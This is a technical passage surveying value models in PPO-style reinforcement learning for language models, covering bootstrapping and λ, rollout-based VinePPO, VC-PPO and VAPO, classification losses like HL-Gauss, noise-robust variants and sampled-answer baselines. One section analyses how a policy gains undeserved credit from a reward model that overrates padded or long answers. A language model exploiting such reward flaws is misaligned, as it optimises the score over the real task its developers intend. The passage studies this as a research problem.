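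According to *Reinforcement Learning*, linear models are guaranteed to converge when they bootstrap from on-policy data. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, which are used as value models for language, and theorists have constructed artificial examples in which nonlinear models diverge even with on-policy data.

Maximisation does not directly cause overestimation in PPO, because the value targets follow the tokens that the policy sampled. A weaker form of overestimation can still appear at λ < 1, since the policy update favours tokens that lead to overrated states. Unlike in deep Q-learning, the policy then visits those states more often, and their real outcomes can correct the predictions. Outliers and scale matter for reward models with unbounded scores, but hardly at all for verifiers that give 0 or 1.

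The lack of discounting makes bootstrapping riskier in another way. An error in a later prediction shrinks by 1% with each step it passes back when γ = 0.99, but doesn't shrink when γ = 1. Suppose a value model overshoots its target by 0.0001 at every token of a 5,000-token answer. With one-step bootstrapped targets, the errors add up to 0.5 at the first token, which is half the difference in value between certain failure and certain success. With λ = 0.95 they add up to 0.025, and with observed returns the error stays at 0.0001.

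Yuan and colleagues question whether language tasks need the lower variance of bootstrapped targets. In simulated robotics and Atari games, rewards accumulate over time, so the return becomes noisier as the task gets longer. A language model usually gets one score at the end. If that score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the return can't exceed 0.25, however long the answer is. They therefore recommend training the value model with λ = 1, which amounts to regression on observed returns, and keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

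They also argue that using different values of λ for the value model and the policy adds no bias to the policy gradient. But the recommendation removes bootstrapping only from the value model's training. The policy's update still uses λ = 0.95, and Schulman and colleagues showed that the value model's errors cause bias there.

Deterministic transitions remove randomness from the environment but not from the policy's own sampling, so they help with regression less than one might expect. A promising half-finished solution can still lead to either a right or a wrong answer. The main practical benefit is that developers can return to any partly written answer and sample many continuations from it to estimate its value directly, though this takes more computation.

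Bootstrapping also loses one of its usual advantages when applied to text. In a maze, many routes pass through the same junction, so what the agent learns there on one route improves its predictions for all the others. Once two partly written answers differ, they never reach the same state again, even if they express the same idea in different words. What the network learns from one after that point improves its predictions for the other only if it generalizes between them.

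Moving targets are still a problem for language models, because the policy changes throughout training. It is less clear whether capacity loss is also a problem. Value models for language have billions of pretrained weights, which should help if Lyle and colleagues' results with large networks carry over. But these models are trained on rewards as sparse as those in the games where the features collapsed.

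Value regression can be hard even when the policy is fixed. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze the policy and trained value models on its observed returns, which rules out both moving targets and bootstrapping. Larger models were still not reliably more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds. They suspect that a single pass through the network is too little computation to judge a partial solution, since predicting whether it will succeed may require working through much of what remains.

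## What value models learn when language models are trained

Researchers can test a value model by comparing its predictions with what the policy then achieves from the same point. A study of simulated robots did this before PPO became standard for language models, and later work repeated the test on models that solve math problems.

### The precedent in robot control

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to walk and hop with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. The value networks learned from targets computed with λ = 0.95. On held-out states, their predictions were close to these targets but differed from the true values by about 50%. A network can match the targets and still be wrong because they consist largely of its own earlier predictions. On the training states, the predictions were also close to the actual returns,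 so the error on held-out states was a failure to generalise.

Ilyas and colleagues then measured how closely repeated gradient estimates agreed when they used no baseline, a value network, or a near-perfect value function fitted to five million state-action pairs. With about 2,000 pairs per update, the usual number, the value network made the estimates only slightly more consistent than using no baseline. The near-perfect function helped much more. But robots trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the value network, so even a poor value network can be very useful.

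Better predictions can also lead to better policies. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) found that value networks for robot control got stuck in poor solutions. They searched among randomly perturbed copies of the network for one that fitted the returns better, and the resulting policies received more reward.

These networks had only two layers of 64 units, and the robots received rewards throughout a run, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models.

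### Checking predictions against fresh rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B with PPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They divided each answer into reasoning steps, typically a line or part of a sentence. They had the current policy write 256 new continuations (rollouts) from the end of a step and used the share that reached the right answer as the reference value.

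If the true value is v, each rollout succeeds with probability v and has variance v(1 − v). The average of K independent rollouts therefore has a standard error of

√(v(1 − v)/K).

| True value | Standard error with 9 rollouts | Standard error with 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.006 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the reference. For the 7B model on MATH, the share of accurate predictions started low and rose to 65% during training. Some errors were large, as when the value model rated nearly hopeless partial solutions as promising or promising ones as nearly hopeless. Errors grew towards the end of an answer, although the outcome should be easier to predict by then. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the value model memorised common openings and could not generalise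 to the more varied text that followed.

In a second test, the value model had to pick which of five next steps, sampled from the same point, had the highest reference value. For much of training, its accuracy was about the 20% expected by chance. Some of these choices were probably near-ties, since most steps hardly change the probability of success. But near-ties cannot explain the whole failure, because estimates from a few rollouts consistently did well on the same test.

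Explained variance, the usual measure of a value model's quality, did not reveal the problem. It was close to 1 when measured against the reference values, which can happen even if the model ignores everything the policy writes. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, the true values have a variance of 0.1625, of which 0.16 comes from differences between prompts and 0.0025 from changes within answers. A model that uses only the prompt would score 0.16/0.1625, or about 0.98, against the true values, but only 0.64 against the noisy outcomes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that explained variance on held-out outcomes rose from 0.52 to 0.79 during PPO for a 7B model that uses tools. Its value models clearly learned something, but the statistic doesn't show whether they could tell a good step from a bad one.

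*Privy to the Foil* (2026), a newer comparison, is more favourable to PPO. It reports that PPO's value model ranked pairs of partial answers correctly 78% of the time at the last position tested, compared with 50% by chance. The test appears to compare different answers to the same prompt, which is easier than choosing between next steps that follow the same partial answer.

To assign credit within an answer, PPO needs the harder kind of judgement, which is whether the value rises or falls from one point to another. Wang and colleagues note that at λ = 1, if the value model predicts a rise between two points where the true value falls, the advantages at those points are in the wrong order.

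### Replacing the value model with rollouts

VinePPO uses rollouts during training as well as for testing. At the end of each reasoning step, the policy writes K = 9 continuations, and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, plus any reward received during the step. Every token in the step gets that advantage. The policy does not train on the continuations themselves.

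In one problem, the model had to find g(4) given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It began by trying to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. VinePPO gave this step an advantage of −0.6 and gave zero to the later steps, which only carried out the mistaken plan. A method that assigns one advantage to the whole answer would have penalised every step equally.

The estimates are unbiased for any K but imprecise. When v is near 0.5, the difference between two independent nine-rollout estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the effect of most steps. These errors are independent, so they average out over training, whereas a value model can repeat the same error on every similar answer. Increasing K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the accuracy of RhoMath 1.1B.

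VinePPO's estimates met the 0.05 criterion 70% to 90% of the time. The high rate must come from the many states where success or failure is almost certain, and it isn't evidence that nine rollouts are usually enough for an uncertain state. When v is 0.5, nine rollouts always fail the criterion, because the closest estimates they can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both datasets with both models, and it also beat GRPO and RLOO. RLOO's baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The gap between VinePPO and PPO was wider on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. All the settings VinePPO shared with PPO had been tuned for PPO. The table shows the compute used on MATH.

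| Model | Time per PPO step | Time per VinePPO step | Steps VinePPO needed to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The step times agree with the total for the larger model, but for the smaller one they would give a speedup of only about 1.9 times. VinePPO also saves the memory that PPO needs for its value model and optimiser, up to 112 GB for a 7B model.

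Those savings may not extend to long reasoning, because the answers in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long. A 1,000-token answer split into ten steps needs 90 rollouts averaging about 500 tokens, or 45,000 extra tokens. With steps of the same size, a 10,000-token answer needs 900 rollouts averaging about 5,000 tokens, or 4.5 million extra tokens. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the answer's length unless developers make the steps longer, which makes the credit less precise.

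### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

PPO's problems are more obvious when answers are long. Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Early in training, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The model scored 5.6% on AIME, while one trained with GRPO scored 35.8%.

They blame two faults in the value model. One is that it starts as a reward model that gives unfinished answers lower scores the less complete they are. As the previous section explained, this makes advantages too high, especially for early tokens. An error that was the same for every possible next token would cancel out, as a baseline does. The harm therefore probably comes from errors that differ between tokens, raising the advantage of a step towards a finished-looking answer more than that of a step that opens a new line of reasoning.

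The other fault is that the final reward decays. It has a weight of λ^k in both the advantage and the value target of a token k places earlier. For a token 100 places earlier, this weight is 0.6% at λ = 0.95 and 37% at λ = 0.99.

Decay also makes bad initial predictions harder to correct. Suppose the value model predicts 1 at every token of a wrong answer that gets a reward of 0. At λ = 0.95, the target for a token 100 places from the end falls only from 1 to 0.994. The rest of the correction has to pass back through the predictions in between over many updates, while the policy learns from the wrong values.

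Yuan and colleagues made two changes, and call the result VC-PPO:

- Value pretraining. They freeze the policy, let it write answers, and train the value model on the observed outcomes before the policy starts to learn.
- Separate values of λ. The value model trains with λ = 1 and the policy keeps a lower λ, as the previous section described.

During the value model's pretraining, its loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as learning the scale of the rewards and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. Stopping pretraining too early lowered accuracy on AIME, which after 100 steps of policy training was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps and 30.1% with 100. Accuracy was only 25.1% with 150 pretraining steps, and they attribute this drop to possible overfitting.

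With both changes, the answers no longer collapsed and AIME accuracy reached 41.9%. The next table shows how the result depended on the policy's λ when the value model used λ = 1.

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for a version with pretraining but without separate values of λ. This version probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the value model, because it matches the last row on another AIME measure and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although the two differ on programming. If so, the result shows the benefit of lowering the policy's λ but doesn't test whether decay in the value targets was harmful.

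With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%, but the two were about equal on GPQA and programming. In a separate comparison, Shan and colleagues found that VC-PPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO shrank during training and was marginal by the end. They were testing a competing method of their own, but their result suggests that the size of the lead depends on the set-up.

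### The follow-up system

In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept both changes and added five more. The system reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. They then removed each of the seven changes in turn.

| Change removed | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate values of λ | 33 |
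| A policy λ that depends on answer length | 45 |
| A higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in a batch | 53 |
| An extra loss that imitates correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers to each prompt, with fewer prompts | 55 |
| All seven (ordinary PPO) | 5 |

This ablation includes the test of value pretraining that Yuan and colleagues did not report. Removing pretraining lowered the score most, and the answers collapsed much as they did with ordinary PPO. The drops from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between the full system and PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the table doesn't show how much of the gap each one accounts for.

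The third change sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 l), where l is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in the advantage add up to 5% of the answer's length, so for a long answer the advantage averages predicted changes over hundreds of tokens instead of about 20.

However, the final reward still has almost no direct effect on early tokens, because its weight shrinks to about e^(−20), or two billionths, over the whole answer, whatever the length. Most tokens still depend on the value model for their credit, but the value model now has to be right about changes over longer stretches of text, which are usually larger and easier to detect.

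Yue and colleagues compare their 60% with reported scores of 50% for DAPO and 47% for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, which both started from the same Qwen model and used no value model. Value predictions don't explain all of their lead. For example, the loss that imitates correct answers accounts for 6 points in the table and would work without a value model.

### Squared error, initialisation or the task

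Value model initialisation is the best-supported explanation for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. Value pretraining raised VAPO's score from 11 to 60, with the same task and still using regression on observed outcomes. Squared error therefore does not by itself make PPO collapse, though it may make the value model worse.

The value models that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested chose poorly between next steps, which needs a different explanation. The experiments used λ = 1, so the final reward did not decay. They also used an automatic check to score answers, so there was probably no reward model whose bias the value model could inherit.

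The value model in Kazemnejad and colleagues' MATH experiment may still have had too little training. They used 512 answers per step for 1,000 steps, or 512,000 in total, while the policy kept changing. VAPO pretrains its value model for 50 steps before the policy changes, which would take about 410,000 answers at its usual batch size of 8,192.

The best settings for λ also suggest that the value models had learned different things. At λ = 1, a value model is only a baseline, while at lower settings its predictions determine which tokens get credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best in a search on the 1.1B model. Yuan and colleagues gained about 12 points by lowering the policy's λ to 0.95 or 0.99. This suggests that their pretrained 32B value model could distinguish useful tokens from useless ones. Model size and pretraining both differed, so the comparison doesn't show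 which of them mattered.

Other evidence points to the task, particularly the number of different partial answers a value model must evaluate. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes answers more varied, PPO's training diverged, while VinePPO learned faster. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that value models predict values that are too similar for different states within the same answer. It finds this "value flattening" in both a language model and a small artificial task, and finds that it worsens as the number of states grows.

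The paper links flattening to the way squared error treats tokens that share one outcome. If V̄ is the average prediction over an answer's tokens and G is the outcome, the average loss is

(V̄ − G)² + Var(V_t),

where the variance is taken over the tokens of that answer. Suppose a successful answer has predictions of 0.4 in its first half and 0.8 in its second. The loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, but predicting 0.6 throughout would cost only 0.16, even if the chance of success really did rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

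The true values still minimise the loss averaged over every possible answer, so the tendency towards flat predictions comes from learning from limited data. According to the paper, neighbouring tokens make this worse because their states are so similar that training on all of them repeats nearly the same update. The paper's remedy is to train the value model on fewer positions in each answer.

Value models with other designs do better than standard ones, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the standard models' errors. Shan and colleagues tested generative critics, which generate text to reach an estimate instead of outputting a number directly. These had lower error than standard value models at every size, improved steadily with size, and varied less between random seeds. The modified value model in *Privy to the Foil* ranked about 94% of pairs correctly at the last position,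 compared with 78% for the standard model.

Both experiments changed more than the loss function, so they don't show how much of the failure was due to it, a question Ilyas and colleagues had asked in 2018. Answering that question for language models requires training the same value model with a different loss, from the same starting weights and on the same answers.

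## Training the value model with other losses

The best-studied alternative to squared error treats value prediction as classification. The network outputs a probability for each of a set of possible values instead of a single number, and the prediction is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. Most of the evidence for this method comes from games and robots. Researchers who designed value models for unreliable rewards in language-model training have mostly tried other changes.

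### From a number to a distribution

If values lie between 0 and 1, we can centre eleven bins at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and have the network output a logit for each. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities p̂ᵢ, and the predicted value is Σ p̂ᵢ zᵢ, where zᵢ is the centre of bin i.

The training target has to become a distribution too. Rounding a target of 0.37 to the nearest bin would give 0.4, and bootstrapping would pass such errors from state to state. Two other methods instead use a distribution whose mean is the target.

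The two-hot method splits the probability between the bins on either side. Since 0.37 is seven tenths of the way from 0.3 to 0.4, the bin at 0.4 gets 0.7 and the bin at 0.3 gets 0.3. (The formula in *Stop Regressing*, by Farebrother and colleagues, has these two weights the wrong way round.)

HL-Gauss centres a normal curve on the target and gives each bin the area under the curve within that bin. Farebrother and colleagues usually set the standard deviation to 0.75 bin widths, which is 0.075 here.

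| Bin | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.462 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Both rows have a mean of 0.37. Training then minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ, where pᵢ is the target probability of bin i. The gradient on each logit is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, which is at most 1 in size, so a single extreme reward cannot dominate a batch as it can under squared error. The drawback is that developers must fix the range of values in advance.

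An ideal value model would predict the same value whether it was trained with cross-entropy or squared error. If a state's targets vary, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the average of the target distributions. The mean of that distribution is the average target, which also minimizes squared error. Any advantage of cross-entropy must therefore come from how a real network learns from limited data and changing targets.

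When the reward is right-or-wrong and the targets are observed returns, every target is 0 or 1. Two-hot then puts all the probability on one of the end bins, so the value model learns to classify partial answers by whether they will pass. The loss also penalizes an error of the same size more when the outcome is nearly certain. Predicting 0.54 when the true value is 0.5 adds 0.003 to the expected loss, while predicting 0.95 when the true value is 0.99 adds 0.025, about eight times as much. Squared error adds 0.0016 in both cases.

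HL-Gauss needs more care with such rewards, because half of a curve centred on 1 lies above 1. With ten bins that span exactly 0 to 1 and the same standard deviation, cutting off the part above 1 and rescaling the rest gives a guaranteed success a mean of 0.93 instead of 1. Extending the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 avoids this.

### Results in games and robotics

Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in existing systems and kept most other settings the same. The table shows their main results.

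| Task | Loss that HL-Gauss replaced | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single Atari games, with networks that combine several expert modules | Squared error | About 30% |
| Many Atari games or variants with one network | Squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle, a word-guessing game | Squared error | 40% |
| Picking up kitchen objects with a simulated robot arm | Squared error | 67% higher peak |
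| Chess without search | Cross-entropy with targets rounded to one bin | 70%, measured on the gap to the Stockfish engine |

With deep Q-learning on 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss scored higher than squared error on about three quarters of the games and at least 10% higher on half. Two-hot did worse than squared error in the same test, so switching to cross-entropy does not guarantee an improvement. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the policies trained with squared error got worse as training went on, while those trained with cross-entropy losses stayed fairly stable.

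The gains were clearest in large networks. On 63 variants of the game Asteroids, enlarging the network beyond a certain size lowered the score substantially with squared error but raised it slightly with HL-Gauss.

Wordle is the closest of these tasks to language-model training. Farebrother and colleagues trained a transformer with 125 million parameters on recorded games by weak players, then measured how often it could finish a partly played game with one guess. HL-Gauss did better at several strengths of the penalty that kept the model close to the recorded play. However, the model learned by a variant of Q-learning, and a Wordle game lasts at most six guesses, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward.

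The chess result is weaker evidence about squared error than its size suggests. The transformer learned to copy Stockfish's evaluations of moves, so its targets never changed. Farebrother and colleagues also left squared error out of the comparison, because earlier work had already found it worse than rounded targets on this task.

### Why classification helped

The softmax could explain the improvement, since it keeps predictions within a fixed range and might stabilise training whatever the loss. To test this, Farebrother and colleagues kept the softmax output and trained its mean with squared error. This did no better than an ordinary value network, either in live play or on recorded games, so the cross-entropy loss accounts for most of the improvement.

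The smoothing in HL-Gauss also matters, since many widths of the normal curve beat two-hot on 13 Atari games. The best standard deviation, in units of value, stayed about the same when the number of bins changed from 21 to 201. This suggests that HL-Gauss helps the network treat nearby values as similar, in addition to reducing overfitting. HL-Gauss also did better than C51, an older method that uses cross-entropy to learn the whole distribution of returns, so predicting that distribution is not what makes classification work.

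Much of the benefit of cross-entropy appears to come from handling targets that change during training. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of artificial targets, each larger than the last but no harder to fit. Networks trained with squared error became slower to fit new targets, while those trained with cross-entropy did not. On recorded Atari games, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared when they replaced Q-learning, whose targets follow the action that currently looks best, with a method that evaluates the fixed policy behind the recordings.

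PPO lies between these two cases, since its value targets don't involve maximisation but its policy keeps changing. Classification may therefore help a language model's value model less than it helped the Atari agents.

HL-Gauss also did better in the tests of noise, but those results are harder to interpret. In one test, Farebrother and colleagues added a random number between 0 and η to every reward in the recorded games, with η at 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As η increased, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. But this noise averages η/2, not zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, it raises the value of a state far from the end of a game by about 50η, or 5 points at the lowest setting. The test therefore combined random error with a large shift in the targets, and HL-Gauss may have done better because it handles either one better.

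Atari experiments often make the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. In a test without these random repeats, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well across the 60 games. HL-Gauss may still help with language models, even though adding a token to a text is also deterministic, because a language model samples its tokens and its returns therefore vary. An Atari agent trained by deep Q-learning nearly always takes the action it rates highest, so its returns vary little once the game is deterministic.

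### VRPO

The methods designed for unreliable rewards use neither the two-hot nor the HL-Gauss loss. VRPO, by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the squared-error loss and adds two constraints on the value model.

The first is an information bottleneck. For each token, the network turns its internal state into the mean and standard deviation of a random vector, draws a sample, and predicts the value from that sample alone. The loss penalizes the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a standard normal. A component that stays standard normal for every text adds no penalty but carries no information, so training encourages the network to pass on only the features that improve its predictions.

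The second constraint uses a frozen output layer from a language model to turn the value model's internal states into next-token probabilities. Extra losses penalise entropy (uncertainty about the next token) and perplexity (low probability for the actual token), but only on the tokens where these measures are highest. Zhu and colleagues intend this to keep the value model sensitive to meaning when the rewards are misleading.

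VRPO was tested on a telephone assistant, using conversations collected by the phone maker Honor. The policy and the reward model both started from Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o scored the trained assistants on three completion rates, and the table shows the average.

| Training step | VRPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 88.1% | 88.2% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.4% | 48.1% |
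| 200 | 83.8% | 48.1% | 36.3% |
| Last | 83.8% | 40.1% | 36.2% |

PPO and GRPO collapsed as their answers grew longer, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a reward model that favours longer answers. VRPO's answers stayed about the same length, but VRPO also ended below its starting point and was no better than PPO at step 50. A developer who could detect the decline and stop early would have gained nothing from VRPO, although its slower decline leaves more time to notice the problem.

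For mathematics and science, Zhu and colleagues labelled each problem by majority vote among five answers from the starting model, so a label is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 38.1% with VRPO and 36.6% with Dr. GRPO. With PPO it reached 34.6%, no better than before training. With a weaker Qwen2.5-7B model, VRPO reached 25.1% and Dr. GRPO 23.7%. That lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, where VRPO was ahead by three of the 30 problems. Its gains and losses on the other six benchmarks cancel out.

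The ablations raise a further doubt. Zhu and colleagues ran them in a setting where the model trains on majority-vote labels for the test questions. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the bottleneck alone averaged 38.5% and the language losses alone 39.3%, both slightly below PPO's 39.5%. Together they averaged 42.4%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as synergy, but because neither change helped alone, that interpretation needs more evidence than a single comparison on small benchmarks.

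### Predicting a distribution of returns

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains the value model to predict 200 quantiles of the return at each token, averaged over three output heads. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of returns fall below. Its loss is nine times as large when the prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount.

DVPO also uses loss terms that narrow the lowest tenth of the distribution, on the theory that very low returns are often noise, and keep the highest tenth wide to encourage exploration. This asymmetry helps only if the errors are mostly undeserved low scores. If a checker wrongly passes bad answers, the errors are in the upper tail, which DVPO preserves.

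DVPO applies the advantage formula to each quantile of the predicted return distribution and averages the results. Because the formula is linear, this equals the ordinary advantage computed from the mean of the quantiles, so the policy never uses the distribution directly. Predicting the distribution can help only by changing how the network learns that mean. With a right-or-wrong reward, the distribution adds no information beyond the mean, which already determines how often the return is 0 or 1.

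The ablations fit this reading. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.6% on the seven benchmarks and PPO 37.3%. Without the risk control, the distributional value model scored 36.4%, below PPO. Changing the number of quantiles to 50 or 500 also lowered the score by at least two points, so the gain depends on careful tuning.

On Honor's conversations, DVPO scored 86.8%, compared with 86.3% before training and 85.2% for PPO. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that severely corrupted or misspecified rewards can still harm DVPO.

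*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quantiles with a flow, a technique from image generation. The value model starts from a random number and predicts a velocity that moves the number towards a plausible return. In training, it receives a point on the straight line between a random start and a target return, and learns to predict the return minus the start. If the start is −0.4 and the return is 1, the halfway point is 0.3 and the correct velocity is 1.4. The loss is again a squared error, with added terms for risk, as in DVPO, and for keeping the paths straight.

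DFPO worked best when the flow took a single step, averaging 40.3% after training on science questions, compared with 38.3% to 39.5% with 5 to 20 steps. If the random starts are independent of the returns, the best velocity for a single step is the expected return minus the start. Adding this velocity to the start gives the expected return, which ordinary regression also predicts. The most successful version of DFPO may therefore have benefited more from its extra constraints than from its model of the distribution.

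It was stable on the Honor data, with 87.3% after 1,000 steps, while PPO fell to 61.6%. The mathematics results are less clear. The next table gives the average on four benchmarks that each of the three papers reports for Qwen3-8B after training on majority-vote labels.

| Method | VRPO paper | DVPO paper | DFPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| PPO | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
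| Reinforce++, which has no value model | 61.4% | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 61.6% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| The paper's own method | 63.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |

The scores for Reinforce++ and Dr. GRPO rose by about 2.5 points between the second paper and the third, which is more than DFPO's lead of 1.8 points over Dr. GRPO. The DFPO paper's main comparisons also leave out VRPO and DVPO, and DVPO's score here is slightly higher than DFPO's. Four runs of VRPO with different random seeds scored within half a point of one another, so the baselines may have shifted because of different settings rather than chance in training.

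The science scores are so low that they provide little information. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet every method scored below 6%. Either the questions were in a harder format or the grading rejected most answers.

The three papers come from one group at Fudan University and Honor, and the dialogue results depend on Honor's own data and scoring rules. The results are promising, but another group still needs to repeat the comparisons with separately tuned baselines.

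### Small ensembles of value models

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, try to reduce the computing resources that PPO's large value model requires. They found that a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters could usefully guide a policy with 8 billion, although on its own it did worse than a full-sized value model.

Averaging two small value models barely helped at first. Both started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same predictions. Liu and colleagues then split the answers to each prompt between the two models. Both still train on every prompt, but with different answers and rewards, so their predictions differ enough to make the average more accurate. Each model is still trained with squared error.

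The method also uses the gap between the two predictions. It excludes the tokens where the models agree most closely from the policy update, on the assumption that little is left to learn there. In one setting that reused each batch several times, skipping the 20% of tokens with the closest agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points. Where the models disagree strongly, the method stops rewarding the policy for varied output, because the variety there may be irrelevant to the reasoning.

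Liu and colleagues trained on 5,000 mathematics questions and report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. Peak memory fell by 20%, and each step took about 20 seconds less. These results are for the full method, so they don't isolate the effect of the ensemble.

### Whether a value model can filter reward noise

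Zhu and colleagues claim that VRPO's value model corrects noisy rewards. How far any value model can do this depends on λ and on the kind of error.

At λ = 1 the value model is only a baseline, so it cannot remove any error from the expected gradient. At lower λ, the credit for early tokens comes mostly from changes in the predicted value, which the model has learned from many answers. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the value model in effect averages over 100 similar answers, the noise in its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise in the score therefore has little effect on the credit for early tokens, but the last few tokens still receive almost all of it.

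Averaging does nothing about an error that recurs. A value model trained on faulty returns learns

V(s) + E[e | s],

the true value plus the average error from that state onwards. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to every padded answer, padding makes no difference to quality, and the true value is 0.5. If the policy pads half the time, the value model learns 0.65 before the choice, 0.8 once padding begins and 0.5 otherwise. At λ = 0, the token that starts the padding gets an advantage of +0.15. A more accurate value model only makes this worse, because it places the undeserved credit on exactly the token that earns it. Cross-entropy, quantiles and flows don't help, since they fit the same faulty returns.

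Image generators trained on rewards have the same limitation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, and a reward model scores the finished image, so a value model must predict that score from a partly denoised image. At the start, the image contains so little information that the best prediction is close to the prompt's average score. Later predictions can distinguish good images from bad ones, but if the reward model overrates bright colours, the value model will too.

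Disagreement between value models, like disagreement between reward models, does not reveal a bias that affects all of the training data. Even if two value models learn from different answers, a preference for padding affects both halves of the data, so the models still agree.

VRPO's bottleneck is also unlikely to remove a length bias. It discards features that don't help to predict the observed reward, and when the reward model favours long answers, length is one of the most helpful features. VRPO's answers still stayed short. The constraints may have made the value model slower to learn the bias, which would fit the gradual fall in its scores after step 100. The language-modelling losses may also have helped, because they are the only part of the design that doesn't depend on the rewards. However, they carry information about which words are likely, and a fluent wrong answer also consists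 of likely words.

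## Replacing the value model with baselines from sampled answers

PPO's value model predicts the expected reward at every token, but a policy gradient can work with one estimate per prompt. Developers can get that estimate without training a separate model by sampling several answers from the policy and averaging their rewards. Most recent methods for language models do this. Liu and colleagues call the change largely pragmatic, because value models take a lot of compute to train at this scale and often fail when rewards are sparse and answers are long.

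### Three baselines

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out (REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient), samples k answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied this older method to language-model alignment. Lambert explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

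GRPO's standardised advantage uses the mean r̄ and standard deviation σ_r of the whole group, including the answer itself:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ_r.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Including an answer's own reward in the mean does little harm, because with k answers, r_i − r̄ is always (k − 1)/k times the RLOO advantage. With eight answers, every advantage is an eighth smaller and the expected gradient points the same way. According to Lambert, the other practical differences from RLOO are that GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate loss term instead of subtracting it from the reward, and may add PPO's clipping.

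ReMax takes its baseline from a single extra answer ȳ, which the policy writes by choosing the most probable token at every step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the advantage as

A = r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ).

The extra answer doesn't depend on which answers the policy happens to sample, so this gradient is also unbiased.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and three are right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

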